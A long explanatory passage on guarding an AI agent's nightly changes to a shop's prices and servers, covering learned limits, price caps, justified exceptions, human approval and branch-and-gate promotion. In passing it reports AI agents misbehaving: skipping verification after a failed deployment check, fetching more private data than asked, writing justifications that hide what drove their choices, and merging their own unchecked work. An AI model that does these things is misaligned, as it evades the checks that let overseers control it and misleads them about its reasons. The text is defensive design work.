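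Short histories cause the opposite problem when the rule flags any value outside the range seen before. *A Unified AI System For Data Quality Control and DataOps Management* (2025) describes a check that does this using the previous ten values. If eleven normal values arrive in random order, the last one is the highest or the lowest 2 times in 11, or about 18% of the time. On the shop's 5,000 prices, that would mean about 909 false alarms a night. In the run the paper describes, this was the only check that fired, on some bond index values. With so many false alarms, a breach is weak evidence that anything is wrong, yet the system can be set to halt the pipeline until somebody resolves it.

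### How software learns limits from past runs

Most of the research on learned limits concerns data pipelines, which copy and transform data on a schedule. Early tools left engineers to do much of the work of setting limits. Amazon's Deequ stores measurements from each run, such as the number of records, and compares them with measurements from later runs. In an example from Packt's *Detecting anomalies*, a check fails if the number of products received has risen by 50% since the previous run. Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues (2018), in *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, also mention algorithms that suggest thresholds from past measurements.

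*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's equivalent, the library with the "drift" comparator mentioned earlier. According to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, hundreds of Google product teams used the system to check several petabytes of data a day. An engineer could specify, for instance, that no payment type's share of the total may move by more than one percentage point between batches, but somebody had to choose that number for each column.

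Tu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Validate by-History*, automated the choice at Microsoft. For each column of data, their program works through these steps:

1. It computes many measurements on each past run, such as the row count, the average and the share of values present.
2. It checks whether each measurement is stable over time. If the row count grows every day (100,000, then 103,000, then 105,000), the program uses the daily differences instead. For a weekly pattern it subtracts the value from seven days before, and if plain differences don't settle down it tries differences of logarithms.
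3. It proposes limits at various distances from the average and calculates an upper bound on each one's false-alarm rate.
4. It damages a copy of the data in 60 ways, for example by multiplying values by 10 or deleting half the rows, and records which limits notice.
5. It keeps adding the limit that catches the most new faults per unit of false-alarm rate, until it has used up a budget such as 0.1%.

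In the second step, the program turns a limit on a value into a rate-of-change cap. The cap is relative to the usual change, so a row count that normally grows by 2,000 a day could trigger an alarm if it didn't grow.

The third step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. If the past values have standard deviation σ, the chance that a normal value lies at least β from the average is at most (σ/β)². In one of the paper's examples, 90% of a column's values are usually present and σ is one percentage point. Limits of 85% and 95% then give false alarms at most 4% of the time, and widening them to 80% and 100% lowers that bound to 1%.

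Chebyshev's inequality gives very conservative limits. To guarantee a rate of 0.1%, β has to be 31.6 standard deviations, whereas 3.3 would be enough if the values followed a bell curve. If the shop's price changes had a standard deviation of 2%, the limits would be 63% and 6.6%. Tu and colleagues use the bell curve only for counts and averages, which add up many separate values. Using it for a single price would be a mistake, because most prices don't change and a few change a lot.

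The program was tested on 2,000 columns over 60 runs each, with 60,000 tests on normal data and 40,000 on substituted or damaged data. It beat more than 20 other methods on combined precision and recall. Deequ and Google's library had high precision but low recall because their standard settings didn't adapt to each column. The program's actual false-alarm rate stayed below the budget, and seven days of history worked nearly as well as 28.

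The comparison is somewhat generous to the new program. One of its two benchmarks used the same ten types of damage that the program had been tuned on. There were also two faulty test cases for every three normal ones, which makes precision look better than it would in a real pipeline, where faults are rare. Only three of the faults were real incidents, though the program caught all three. The false-alarm budget applies to each column, so 5,000 columns at 0.1% could again mean up to five false alarms a night.

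### Newer systems

Learned limits have since become an ordinary product feature. *Detecting anomalies in data quality*, a documentation page for Snowflake's commercial database, describes a model that predicts a range for a table's row count from its history and flags any count outside that range.

In *Zero-Scan Data Quality*, Verma, Rawat and colleagues (2026) monitor more than 200,000 tables at LinkedIn for unusual row counts and missing values. They read statistics that the storage system already keeps, which takes less than 1% of the computing once needed to scan just 3,000 tables in full. Routine maintenance looked like data changes and added noise to the alarms, so they began recording which program made each write. The shop could do the same and judge the agent's changes separately from a person's. Verma and colleagues don't report how many of their alarms are false.

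One LinkedIn incident shows how hard it is to choose a single limit. An old job marked every record in an important table as inactive and dropped about 3% of the rows, which affected 17 other applications. A 10% cap on changes in row count would have missed the error, while a cap on how many records may change status would have caught it at almost any setting.

Language models can now also write the rules. In *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026) gave three models examples of faulty records and asked for rules to catch similar faults. Rules that worked on their original example caught, on average, about 87% of other faults of the same type. With no false positives allowed, the final rule sets caught at least half the faulty records in four of the five datasets.

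On the fifth dataset, of tax records, loosening the standard slightly to allow six false positives raised the share of faults caught by about 70 percentage points, to 99.6%. On flight data, a similar relaxation brought only 9% more coverage for 6.7% more false positives. It therefore makes sense to measure the trade-off on one's own data before choosing a limit. These rules test single records, so they would not replace a cap.

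A model may not be necessary for this. In *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026), a basic set of handwritten tests caught 7 of 16 planted faults. The set caught all 16 after model-written tests were added, but it also did so when more handwritten tests were added instead.

Some faults don't push any single number over its limit. *BaseCamp* (2026) describes an AI agent that monitors DNA sequencing by comparing measurements from several stages with those of earlier runs. The agent flagged problems a median of less than an hour after a batch finished, compared with six days when people waited for an implausible result. Such an agent is more expensive and less predictable than a cap.

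### Fixed and adaptive limits

A limit can be fixed, or it can adapt to recent data. *From Ad-Hoc Scripts to Orchestrated Pipelines* (2026) describes a fixed rule that fires if the volume of incoming data drops by 90%. The rule catches catastrophic failures well but handles weekends, holidays and gradual decline poorly.

An adaptive limit can compare Sunday with earlier Sundays, but it still has trouble with Christmas, which comes once a year. Where possible, Meta compares servers that have received a change with servers that haven't, at the same moment. A holiday affects both groups, so its effect largely cancels out. This comparison works for results such as error rates, but not for the shop's prices, because the agent chooses those itself.

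The danger of an adaptive limit is that a slow fault becomes part of the history. Suppose the shop holds any price more than three standard deviations from its average over the last 30 nights, and the agent raises the kettle's price by the same amount every night. After 30 nights of this, the sums are:

```
new price above the 30-night average:       15.5 steps
standard deviation of those 30 prices:      8.7 steps
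distance in standard deviations:            15.5 / 8.7 = 1.8
```

The size of the step cancels out, so a steady rise of 5 cents a night and one of $5 a night both end up 1.8 standard deviations above the average, and by then neither triggers an alarm. The limit may well trigger one when the rise begins and the history still shows little variation, but if nobody responds, the alarms stop while the price keeps climbing. The remedy is to put a fixed limit, such as the list-price rule, around the adaptive one.

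Fixed limits need maintenance too. KL and colleagues found that a well-tuned check becomes less accurate as the service around it changes, while its owner moves on to other work. Meta now lets owners test a proposed limit against 30 days of past data, including known incidents, before they adopt it. Along with better default settings and other changes, this reduced the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Two senior engineers checked 500 failures by hand and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low. The paper doesn't give recall for the same period, so some of the improvement could have come from looser limits that also miss more faults.

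The shop can run a similar test with little effort. It can replay the last 30 nights of price changes under several limits and count how many each limit blocks. It can then insert some errors, such as misplaced decimal points, and count how many of those each limit catches.

### RiskGate

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes RiskGate, a system that sets adaptive limits for AI agents. RiskGate monitors how often an agent takes each kind of action, not how far a value moves. It compares the last 300 transaction outcomes and the last 200 tool calls with a reference mix, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It sets each threshold by simulating 5,000 normal windows and finding the difference that few of them exceed.

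An alarm on either measure counts, so two tests at 1% each would give nearly 2% false alarms. RiskGate therefore allows each test 0.5%, which keeps the total at or below 1% even if the two are related. It then tries out different thresholds and favors those that score best, with these points:

| | Change was bad | Change was fine |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| Allowed | −1.0 | +0.5 |

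These scores weight false alarms and misses equally, although Marín and Chaudhary say they penalize false alarms more heavily. Blocking a bad change scores 2.5 points more than allowing it, and allowing a good change scores 2.5 points more than blocking it. Under these scores, the system should therefore block a change only if it is more likely than not to be bad, whereas the shop's costs justified blocking at a 1% chance. An operator who copied the default scores could end up with limits that are far too loose.

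RiskGate also has a component that tightens limits in response to drift but can't loosen them. This prevents an attacker from gradually training the system to accept bad behavior, but blocks on harmless actions can accumulate until an operator intervenes. The scoring is also difficult in practice because it may take months to learn whether a change was bad.

So far the case for RiskGate is theoretical. Marín and Chaudhary have written the software, compared its design with a published list of agent failures and worked through two attack scenarios mathematically. They also prove that the tightening mechanism always has a permitted action available, but this is because stopping the agent is always permitted. They leave measurements of detection and false alarms to future work, so there is no evidence yet that RiskGate would do better than a fixed cap.

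### Price limits on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have capped price moves for decades. On many exchanges, a share can't trade more than a set percentage above or below the previous day's closing price. This resembles the shop's nightly cap with clamping, and researchers have studied what happens when trading would otherwise push a price past the limit.

Kim and Rhee (1997), in *Price Limit Performance*, compared shares on the Tokyo exchange that hit their daily limit with shares that came close. The shares that hit the limit were more likely to keep moving in the same direction the next day, and they stayed volatile for longer. If limits worked by giving overexcited traders time to calm down, prices should have tended to turn back instead. This suggests that the limit had mostly delayed a price that traders were going to reach anyway. The comparison is imperfect because shares that hit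 the limit may have had bigger news than those that stopped short.

A limit can also change behavior before anyone reaches it. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that prices on the Taiwan exchange sped up as they approached the upper limit, and found weaker evidence of the same effect near the lower one. The usual explanation is that traders hurry because they fear being unable to trade once the price hits the limit.

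China's market-wide circuit breaker is the best-known failure. From January 2016, a 5% move in an index of 300 large companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Falling prices triggered both on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7% almost as soon as trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so the breaker doesn't fully explain the falls.

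The Tokyo result also applies to the shop. If the kettle's cost rises from $27 to $37.80 and the right price is now $42, a 10% cap with clamping takes four nights to raise the price from $30 to $42. At the first night's price of $33, the shop loses $4.80 on every kettle it sells. If the harness rejects large changes instead of clamping them, the price stays at $30 and the shop loses $7.80 a kettle until somebody intervenes.

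The rush toward the limit mostly doesn't carry over to the shop's agent. Traders speed up because other traders might get out first, but the agent isn't competing with anyone to change a price. I'm speculating, but something similar might happen if several agents shared one nightly allowance of changes, since each would do better by using it early. The shop could avoid this by giving each agent its own allowance.

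## Letting a large change through for a stated reason

Some large changes are correct. Suppose the shop launches a new product at 6 a.m. and needs 200 servers instead of its usual 40. Under the 25% cap with clamping, the agent would take eight nights to reach 200. If the harness rejected the change outright, the site would probably fail soon after the launch. So the cap needs an exception. Usually, a change can exceed the cap if it has a stated reason, which is a recorded justification for the change.

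The weakest kind of stated reason is free text written by the agent. A structured claim, such as a ticket number, a source document or a measured load, is stronger because code can test it. The organization can also require approval from someone other than the agent. This should be the strongest option, but it depends on how carefully the approver reviews the change.

### One launch and three kinds of reason

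An agent might propose 200 servers at 2 a.m. and give the reason "Scaling up for today's product launch." If the reason field accepts free text, the harness can check only that the field isn't empty, so the change passes. It would also pass if the launch were next month, or if the agent had misread an article about a competitor's launch.

With a structured claim, the agent has to give a ticket number from the company's launch calendar, which it can read but not edit. The harness then looks up the ticket itself:

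```
def server_exception(new_servers, ticket_id, now):
    ticket = launch_calendar.get(ticket_id)
    if ticket is None:
        return "hold"
    if not ticket.scale_from <= now <= ticket.scale_until:
        return "hold"
    allowed = 1.25 * ticket.expected_peak / 100
    return "pass" if new_servers <= allowed else "hold"
```

Suppose the ticket forecasts a peak of 16,000 requests a second and each server handles 100. With a 25% margin added, the launch needs 200 servers, so the change passes. If the forecast were 8,000, the harness would hold anything above 100 servers, even though the launch is real. Measured load wouldn't help as evidence here, because at 2 a.m. the extra traffic hasn't arrived yet.

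If the shop requires approval, the harness sends the proposal to a person. But nobody looks at the shop until 9 a.m., three hours after the launch, so someone has to either be on call or approve a range the afternoon before, such as "up to 200 servers from 2 a.m. to midnight". The harness can test an advance approval too, much like the ticket.

| Reason required | Launch today, 200 servers needed | Launch next month | Launch today, 100 servers needed |
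|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | passes | passes | passes |
| Ticket tested by code | passes | held | held |
| A person's approval | passes once someone answers | depends on whether they check the date | depends on whether they do the sum |

The more harm a wrong exception could do, the stronger the reason for it should be. If a server costs 20 cents an hour, 160 unneeded ones cost $224 by 9 a.m., when somebody can turn them off. A ticket is enough reason to risk that. Before letting an agent delete thousands of customer records, the shop would want a person's approval as well as a ticket.

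### Whether a reason makes the agent look again

People argue that requiring a reason leaves a record, makes the agent reconsider the change, and gives code something to verify.

The record is particularly useful for changes whose numbers look normal. *Decision Intelligence Runtime* (Huk, 2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds a slightly late package because the customer says the delay ruined a wedding. The refund is small, so it passes every numerical limit, and only the agent's written reason shows that it ignored the policy. Huk suggests that people read a random 5–10% of such reasons. This is one engineer's design and hasn't been measured, but sampling takes little effort.

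Requiring a free-text reason wouldn't have stopped the Cloudflare cleanup task described earlier. Its programmer would probably have made it write "customer asked for removal" beside each deletion, and it would have started writing that beside all 4,306 prefixes. A required field for the customer's request number would have been empty for nearly all of them.

There is less support for the idea that writing a reason makes an agent more careful. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and found that all of them fetched more private data than the user asked for, such as a transaction history when the user said "check my balance". When models had to write a justification for each planned data request, tied to the user's words, and drop any they couldn't justify, the excess fell by 43%, weighted by how much personal data it exposed.

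Most of the benefit came from dropping requests. When models wrote justifications but dropped nothing, the excess rose in three of four models, and longer justifications weren't associated with more restraint. A model that has just written an argument for an action may become more likely to take it. The experiment covered reading data rather than changing it, but it suggests that a required reason does little unless something can reject it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, also cites work where asking for an explanation made a model's answers worse.

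An agent's decision to check evidence also depends on how easy it is to check. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), four models chose whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system. In one set of 50 scenarios, all four inspected every time when doing so lost them no points and created no further duties. When inspecting lost them 60 points, against a reward of 100 for a successful deployment, the rate fell to between 18% and 72%. The shop should therefore make its launch calendar easy to query, and have the harness query it whether or not the agent does.

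### How well stated reasons match what drove the action

The main objection to stated reasons is that a language model can easily write a plausible one for almost any change. The reason may also have little to do with what led the model to propose the change. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what influenced the output.

The usual test plants a hint in a question, such as a note that an expert favors answer C. If the model switches to C, researchers check whether its text mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test 41,832 times on 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Young used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their working 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues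 that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

A reason field in a change request is more like a model's final answer than its working. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognized, though short answers leave out most of the working anyway. The exact percentages are also uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same texts gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

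Explanations written afterwards are even less reliable. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert or other outside judge made four models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their choice, three of the models gave that sentence as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. An engineer who asks the shop's agent at 9 a.m. why it wanted 200 servers is asking for much the same kind of explanation.

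The shop's agent gets nearly all its information through tools, which seems to make it less likely to disclose what influenced its decisions. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models identical text about a person's preferences, such as their politics, either in the user's message or in a tool result. When the text came from a tool, every model more often followed the preference without recording a decision to do so in its working, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap on seven models but widened it on four.

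These experiments are about quiz questions and opinions, which are quite different from server counts. Tafveez's test is more similar, because the models made deployment decisions and justified them in three to five sentences. Tafveez changed one detail of a scenario at a time, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the new justification mentioned the detail.

Justifications nearly always mentioned some changes, such as the removal of a cost. But presenting the evidence as a named report, with no new information about the risk, changed 48–80% of decisions, and only 20–68% of justifications mentioned it. Conversely, when Tafveez raised the stated probability of a problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in over 90% of its justifications but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Tafveez chose cases where a change was likely to matter, and used only 25 per model for the report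 test, so these figures don't show how often justifications mislead in general.

A fluent explanation doesn't guarantee good judgment either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared six frontier models that guessed an author's age group from the author's writing and later explained their mistakes. The model that described its own bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

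Training may make a model's stated reasons more reliable. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), untrained models almost never acknowledged a hint. After training on explanations, a 397-billion-parameter model did as well as Claude Opus, which had read the same transcripts as an outside observer, but an 8-billion-parameter model didn't improve. Matching Opus is a modest standard, because on one of the two tests Opus always said the hint had affected the answer, whether or not it had.

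*From Plausible to Actionable* doubts that models' explanations are faithful, but it also argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit them. Even so, none of these results would justify letting a fivefold change through just because the agent gave a one-sentence reason for it.

### Evidence that the agent did not write

The best reply to this objection is that the harness can allow a change if the stated reason justifies it, even if the reason isn't faithful. If the calendar has a launch today with a forecast of 16,000 requests a second, then 200 servers is a sensible number, whatever led the model to propose it. Faithfulness still matters to an engineer who wants to predict what the agent will do next.

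This works only if the evidence comes from somewhere the agent can't write. An agent that can create tickets can create one to support its own request, even without malicious intent, since opening a ticket is a normal step in a lot of work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system of checks on agents' tool calls that follows this principle. The software around the model reads the facts directly from the official database, so planting a note that the customer has already approved something has no effect. A user's confirmation applies only to the exact proposal they saw, and only once.

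*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) describes how to organize such checks. Each kind of action has a list of facts that must be true. Sending an email, for example, requires a trusted recipient, a message that matches what the user wanted and an allowed attachment. Separate programs certify each fact, and a gate then allows the action, blocks it or asks. It asks when the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, and blocks when the evidence contradicts the action or its required source is missing. For the shop, the gate would ask if the forecast were missing and block the change if the launch were dated next month.

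Requiring evidence first also targets a common failure among agents. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested ten combinations of model and harness on 656 cases. The agents were right 78–98% of the time when they only had to judge whether a proposed action was justified, but success fell to 31–61% when they had to gather the evidence and then take a single action themselves. They often acted before establishing what they needed to know, though they usually acted correctly once they had the evidence.

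Lin and colleagues scored the agents with ordinary code that read the record of tool calls and their effects, without looking at the model's reasoning. The code also checked that the evidence applied to the action in question. Reading the amount of one charge doesn't justify refunding another, even if the amounts match, and last month's launch ticket doesn't justify today's servers. The drawback is that somebody had to specify the required evidence for every case, and the shop would have to do the same for each kind of exception it allows.

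Some evidence is prose that simple code can't interpret, such as an email announcing a launch. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) handles this with a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited source, not the conversation that produced the claim. The call checks whether the source fully supports the claim but can't check whether the email is true, so the shop should accept only sources that outsiders can't send or edit.

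Anthropic made a similar choice for the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. Adding those explanations and the tools' results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But without them, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

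Even so, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions of this kind. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a real instruction as permission for more than it covered. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history. A launch ticket could be misread in the same way, as permission to cut prices as well as add servers. The shop's code therefore compares the ticket with the number of servers rather than only checking that the ticket exists.

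The code should also calculate that number itself. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language-model agents play poker in a simulator where every decision had a known correct action. In 13.9% of decisions, an agent reached a conclusion that contradicted a rule it had just stated. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate to 6.8%. For any rule as simple as the one for servers, a few lines of code would cut it to zero.

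### People who approve nearly everything

How well human approval works depends on how much attention the reviewer pays. As described earlier, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The testers' result is stronger evidence of carelessness, because every tester saw a command they should have refused. Careful users would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were fine.

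Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. In all, 62% had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. An annoying approval step may therefore protect less than its designer thinks.

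The same users reject proposed plans far more often than commands, perhaps because plans are rarer and matter more. Plans are also more a matter of taste, which may explain some of the difference.

The shop can estimate how rare its requests should be from the figures used earlier for choosing a cap. On those figures, the cap catches about 33 badly wrong prices a year. With a limit that also stops five correct prices a night, the reviewer gets about 1,860 requests a year and should refuse fewer than 2% of them. A better set of limits might stop one correct price every ten nights. If structured claims then clear nine in ten of those and none of the errors, the sums become:

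```
correct changes left to review:   36.5 * 0.1 = about 4 a year
wrong changes to review:          about 33 a year
share the reviewer should refuse: 33 / 37 = about 90%
```

A person who gets three requests a month, most of them wrong, has a reason to read each one. The experiments don't establish a safe number of requests. The paid testers did poorly even at the start, and much worse after 50 prompts in one session. The shop could test its reviewers by slipping in a bad request every month or two and counting how many they refuse.

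### Raising the limit instead of skipping the checks

In *Design for Recovery*, chapter 9 of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Joyner, McCune and colleagues advise engineers to prepare for urgent exceptions by building a change mechanism that can run as fast as anyone could ever need, then controlling its usual speed with a separate policy. In an emergency, an engineer raises the limit in the policy and uses what they call "your regular push system turned up to maximum", so the change goes through the same software as every other change.

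Google's policy was to install a new standard set of Linux files on its data center machines every month, and its engineers built their tools around that schedule. Urgent security patches for individual programs didn't fit the schedule, so the engineers added exceptions until the system became hard to manage. They then rebuilt it to handle each software package separately and to set the rate of change separately from the software that makes the change. For an emergency release, they now adjust some rate limits and approve faster delivery for one type of package.

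The shop could do the same with its servers. The program that sets the server count would accept any reasonable number, and a separate file would hold the 25% limit. For the launch, a person or a verified ticket would raise that limit to 400% (from 40 servers to 200) until midnight. The gate would still test the new configuration on a branch, and the assertion would still count healthy servers ten minutes after the commit.

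Many systems instead have an emergency route that skips the checks, often a command option such as "force" or "skip verification". This is quick to build, but it removes protection when people are under pressure and most likely to make mistakes. Engineers rarely use the route, so they may discover only during an outage that it doesn't work. Joyner and colleagues mention an internal analysis of Google's outages from 2015 to 2018, which traced a meaningful share, though not most, to someone acting alone without any engineering or procedural safety check.

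Agents make a bypass riskier because they can find it too. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, an agent's deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped verification. Separating the limit from the mechanism doesn't help if the agent can edit the limit, so its credentials shouldn't let it write to the policy file.

A raised limit also needs an end date, or it gradually becomes the normal limit. Joyner and colleagues generally advise against making systems depend on the time of day, because clocks can be wrong during a recovery, but they make an exception for access that is meant to expire.

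The main drawback of Google's approach is that a mechanism built to act as fast as possible can also do damage that fast if someone sets the policy wrongly. Cloudflare's cleanup task did less harm than it might have because it deleted prefixes one at a time. Joyner and colleagues accept a fixed limit inside the mechanism when nobody can imagine needing to exceed it. Their example is a version counter that can rise by at most one a second and would take billions of years to run out. The shop might build in a ceiling of 1,000 servers, which no launch ticket could raise.

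## Holding a change on a branch before it goes live

A change can pass every cap, or exceed one for a good reason, and still contain an error that only a test of the whole change can reveal. Such a test can run on a proposed-change branch, the separate version where a change waits before it goes live. The shop's agent can rewrite the prices on its branch fifty times in a night, and customers keep seeing the old prices until a program merges the branch into the live version.

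*BranchBench* (2026), a benchmark for databases that agents use, defines a database branch as a state that has its own name, changes independently of its parent and shares as much unchanged data as possible with that parent. Sharing data reduces the storage a branch needs. On the harmless night described earlier, 4,820 of the 5,000 prices wouldn't need a second copy.

The branch holds the proposed prices, and a staging environment is a second copy of the whole running system, without customers, where the prices can be tried out, for example by placing a test order. People often confuse the two. Google's *Data Processing Pipelines*, a chapter of its workbook on site reliability engineering, recommends giving staging a full copy of the live data or at least a representative part of it. A canary differs from both because it runs the change on part of the live system, so if two of the shop's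 40 servers get a bad configuration, real customers get the errors.

### Four ways to hold a change

Code changes are usually held in a pull request, which is a request for a project's owners to merge a set of file changes into the main version. The reviewer sees each changed line beside the old one, and automatic tests run on the result. Merging is a version-control commit, so the live system may not change until somebody deploys the new code.

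Infrastructure tools such as Terraform produce a plan instead. The tool compares the servers and databases that exist with the ones the new configuration specifies, then lists what it would create, change and destroy. A second command applies the plan. A gate can count the planned deletions and hold any plan that destroys a database, but it can't test the new servers because they don't exist yet.

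Some databases and data lakes (stores of large tables kept as files) can branch the data itself. Apache Iceberg, an open format for such tables, records every version of a table as a snapshot, and a branch is a name that points to one. Adapted to the shop, the commands in Apache Iceberg's *Branching and Tagging* look like this:

```
ALTER TABLE shop.prices SET TBLPROPERTIES ('write.wap.enabled'='true');
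ALTER TABLE shop.prices CREATE BRANCH tonight RETAIN 7 DAYS;
SET spark.wap.branch = tonight;
-- the agent writes its prices and a script tests them
CALL catalog.system.fast_forward('shop.prices', 'main', 'tonight');
```

The last line moves the name "main" to the newest snapshot on the branch, so all the new prices appear at once. But all branches of an Iceberg table share one list of columns, so if the agent drops a column while working on its branch, the column disappears from the live table too.

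The simplest form, a two-phase write, needs no special database. A program stores its proposed changes in a temporary location, a separate step validates them, and a later step applies them only if they pass. A job that deletes old accounts would first write a list of account numbers to a file. Coucke, Sodt and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil*, point out that one wrong value in such a job's selection rule could remove every user's data. With a two-phase write, a script could detect that the list was far too long before the first deletion. The same check could have flagged Cloudflare's list of 4,306 prefixes.

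Data engineering has a nearly identical method called write-audit-publish, the "wap" in the commands above. Moffatt writes in *Data Engineering Patterns* that a talk by Netflix popularized it in 2017. Publishing can mean merging a branch, copying rows out of a temporary table or switching a flag that tells queries which rows to include. The name, at least, hasn't spread far. When Moffatt asked on Reddit, five of about 110 people said they used the pattern and 96 had never heard of it.

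### A gate for the shop's prices

Suppose the agent cuts the price of a soup bowl from $5.00 to $4.60 one night, along with 179 other changes. The cut is 8%, so it passes the 10% cap. The shop also sells packs of four bowls for $18.80, and the agent doesn't change that price. Four single bowls used to cost $20.00 and would now cost $18.40, which is 40 cents less than the pack.

The gate starts by comparing the branch with the live shop:

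```
items, live and branch:     5,000 and 5,000
prices changed:             180
largest rise and fall:      6% and 8%
servers:                    40 -> 44
```

Nothing here looks wrong. The gate then runs its tests on the branch:

- Every item has a price above zero.
- No item costs less than the shop pays for it, unless it has a clearance ticket.
- No multipack costs more than the same items bought singly.
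- A test server starts with the new configuration and shows the new prices.
- A test order for three items adds up to the right total.

The bowls fail the third test. No cap could have caught this, because the error is in how two prices compare, and one of them didn't change.

The rule for promotion, which decides whether the branch goes live, also needs care. Python's `all` function returns true for an empty list, so a rule that only asks whether all the results are passes will promote the branch if the test program crashes before producing any. A safer rule names the tests it expects:

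```
def gate(results, required):
    if set(results) != set(required):
        return "hold"
    if all(r == "pass" for r in results.values()):
        return "promote"
    return "hold"
```

Holding the whole branch also delays 179 good prices. The harness could instead remove the bowl's new price and rerun all the tests, since removing one change can break another that depended on it. The server count should have its own branch, so that a problem with the bowl's price can't delay extra capacity. But a reduced price and the "sale" label beside it should share a branch so that they go live together.

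Coucke and colleagues describe similar rules for releasing new versions of Google's batch jobs, which process large amounts of data on a schedule. A validation script compares counts, such as the number of records changed, with those from earlier runs. Better still, the old and new versions both process the same input without writing to live data, and the script compares their output. A less critical job might need one successful run before promotion, while a riskier one might need a week of them. A weekly job that needs two good runs before each of three promotions takes six weeks to reach production.

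Such a trial suits a program that behaves the same way from week to week, but the shop's agent may behave differently from one day to the next, so the gate has to test its output every night. Holding back every change isn't safe either. Google once stopped all changes to its batch jobs because they had caused problems, and the freeze led to another outage when the jobs' dependencies changed.

### Agents on branches of a data lake

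*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the branching system at Bauplan, a company that runs data lakes for agents and employs several of the paper's authors. The system addresses a problem with pipelines that update several tables. If a run crashes after updating the first of three tables, the live data mixes one new table with two old ones. Each table is valid by itself, so tests that check one table at a time find nothing wrong.

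GitLake runs each pipeline on a temporary branch and merges it only if every step succeeds. Readers see all the new tables or none of them. After a failure, the branch stays open so an engineer or an agent can find out what went wrong.

Leaving an abandoned branch open creates a subtler danger, which Sheng and colleagues found with Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for states that break its rules. For example, a run at the shop might write new prices but crash before it updates the sale labels. A second agent, asked to correct delivery fees, might then start its own branch from the abandoned one. When the second branch merges, the half-finished prices go live with the delivery fees. Forbidding branches on branches would prevent this, but it would also stop an agent from resuming a long job at the step that failed. Sheng and colleagues leave the problem for future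 work. A gate that compared the second agent's whole branch with the live shop would at least show the price changes that agent had not been asked to make.

Branching can be fast enough for unattended agents. Bauplan's customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, about 95% of them in under 80 milliseconds, and only about ten merges in 100,000 conflict. Other databases may do worse, since *BranchBench* found that a single agent's workload pushed existing designs to their limits.

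Review is harder to speed up. Spending one minute on each of 200,000 branches a week would take 83 full-time reviewers. The real number would be lower because many branches never reach a merge, but Sheng and colleagues also expect verification to become the bottleneck soon, which is a strong argument for automatic gates.

Branches also make it easier to check what an agent did, as opposed to what it reports. Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Issues*, tested agents on hundreds of data tasks at Bauplan. For each task, their program created a writable branch, recorded the starting state, let the agent work and compared the resulting tables with the intended ones. Read-only tasks had to include a check that nothing had changed. Schneider and colleagues used the scores to improve the agents' written instructions, which raised results on unseen tasks by up to 28.6%. Workflows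 that combined several sets of instructions improved only slightly.

### Write access only to the branch

A gate only works if the agent can't bypass it. Both Bauplan papers include a short sample script that creates a branch, runs a pipeline on it and merges the result into the live data. The script in *GitLake* calls a verification function before merging, while the one in *Skill Issues* merges as soon as the run finishes without an error. Sample scripts leave things out, but an agent that copies either one and has credentials to merge decides for itself whether its work is good enough.

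The shop can prevent this by dividing the permissions among three programs:

| Program | Live prices | Branch | Gate's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read | write | none |
| Gate | read | read | read |
| Promoter | write | read | none |

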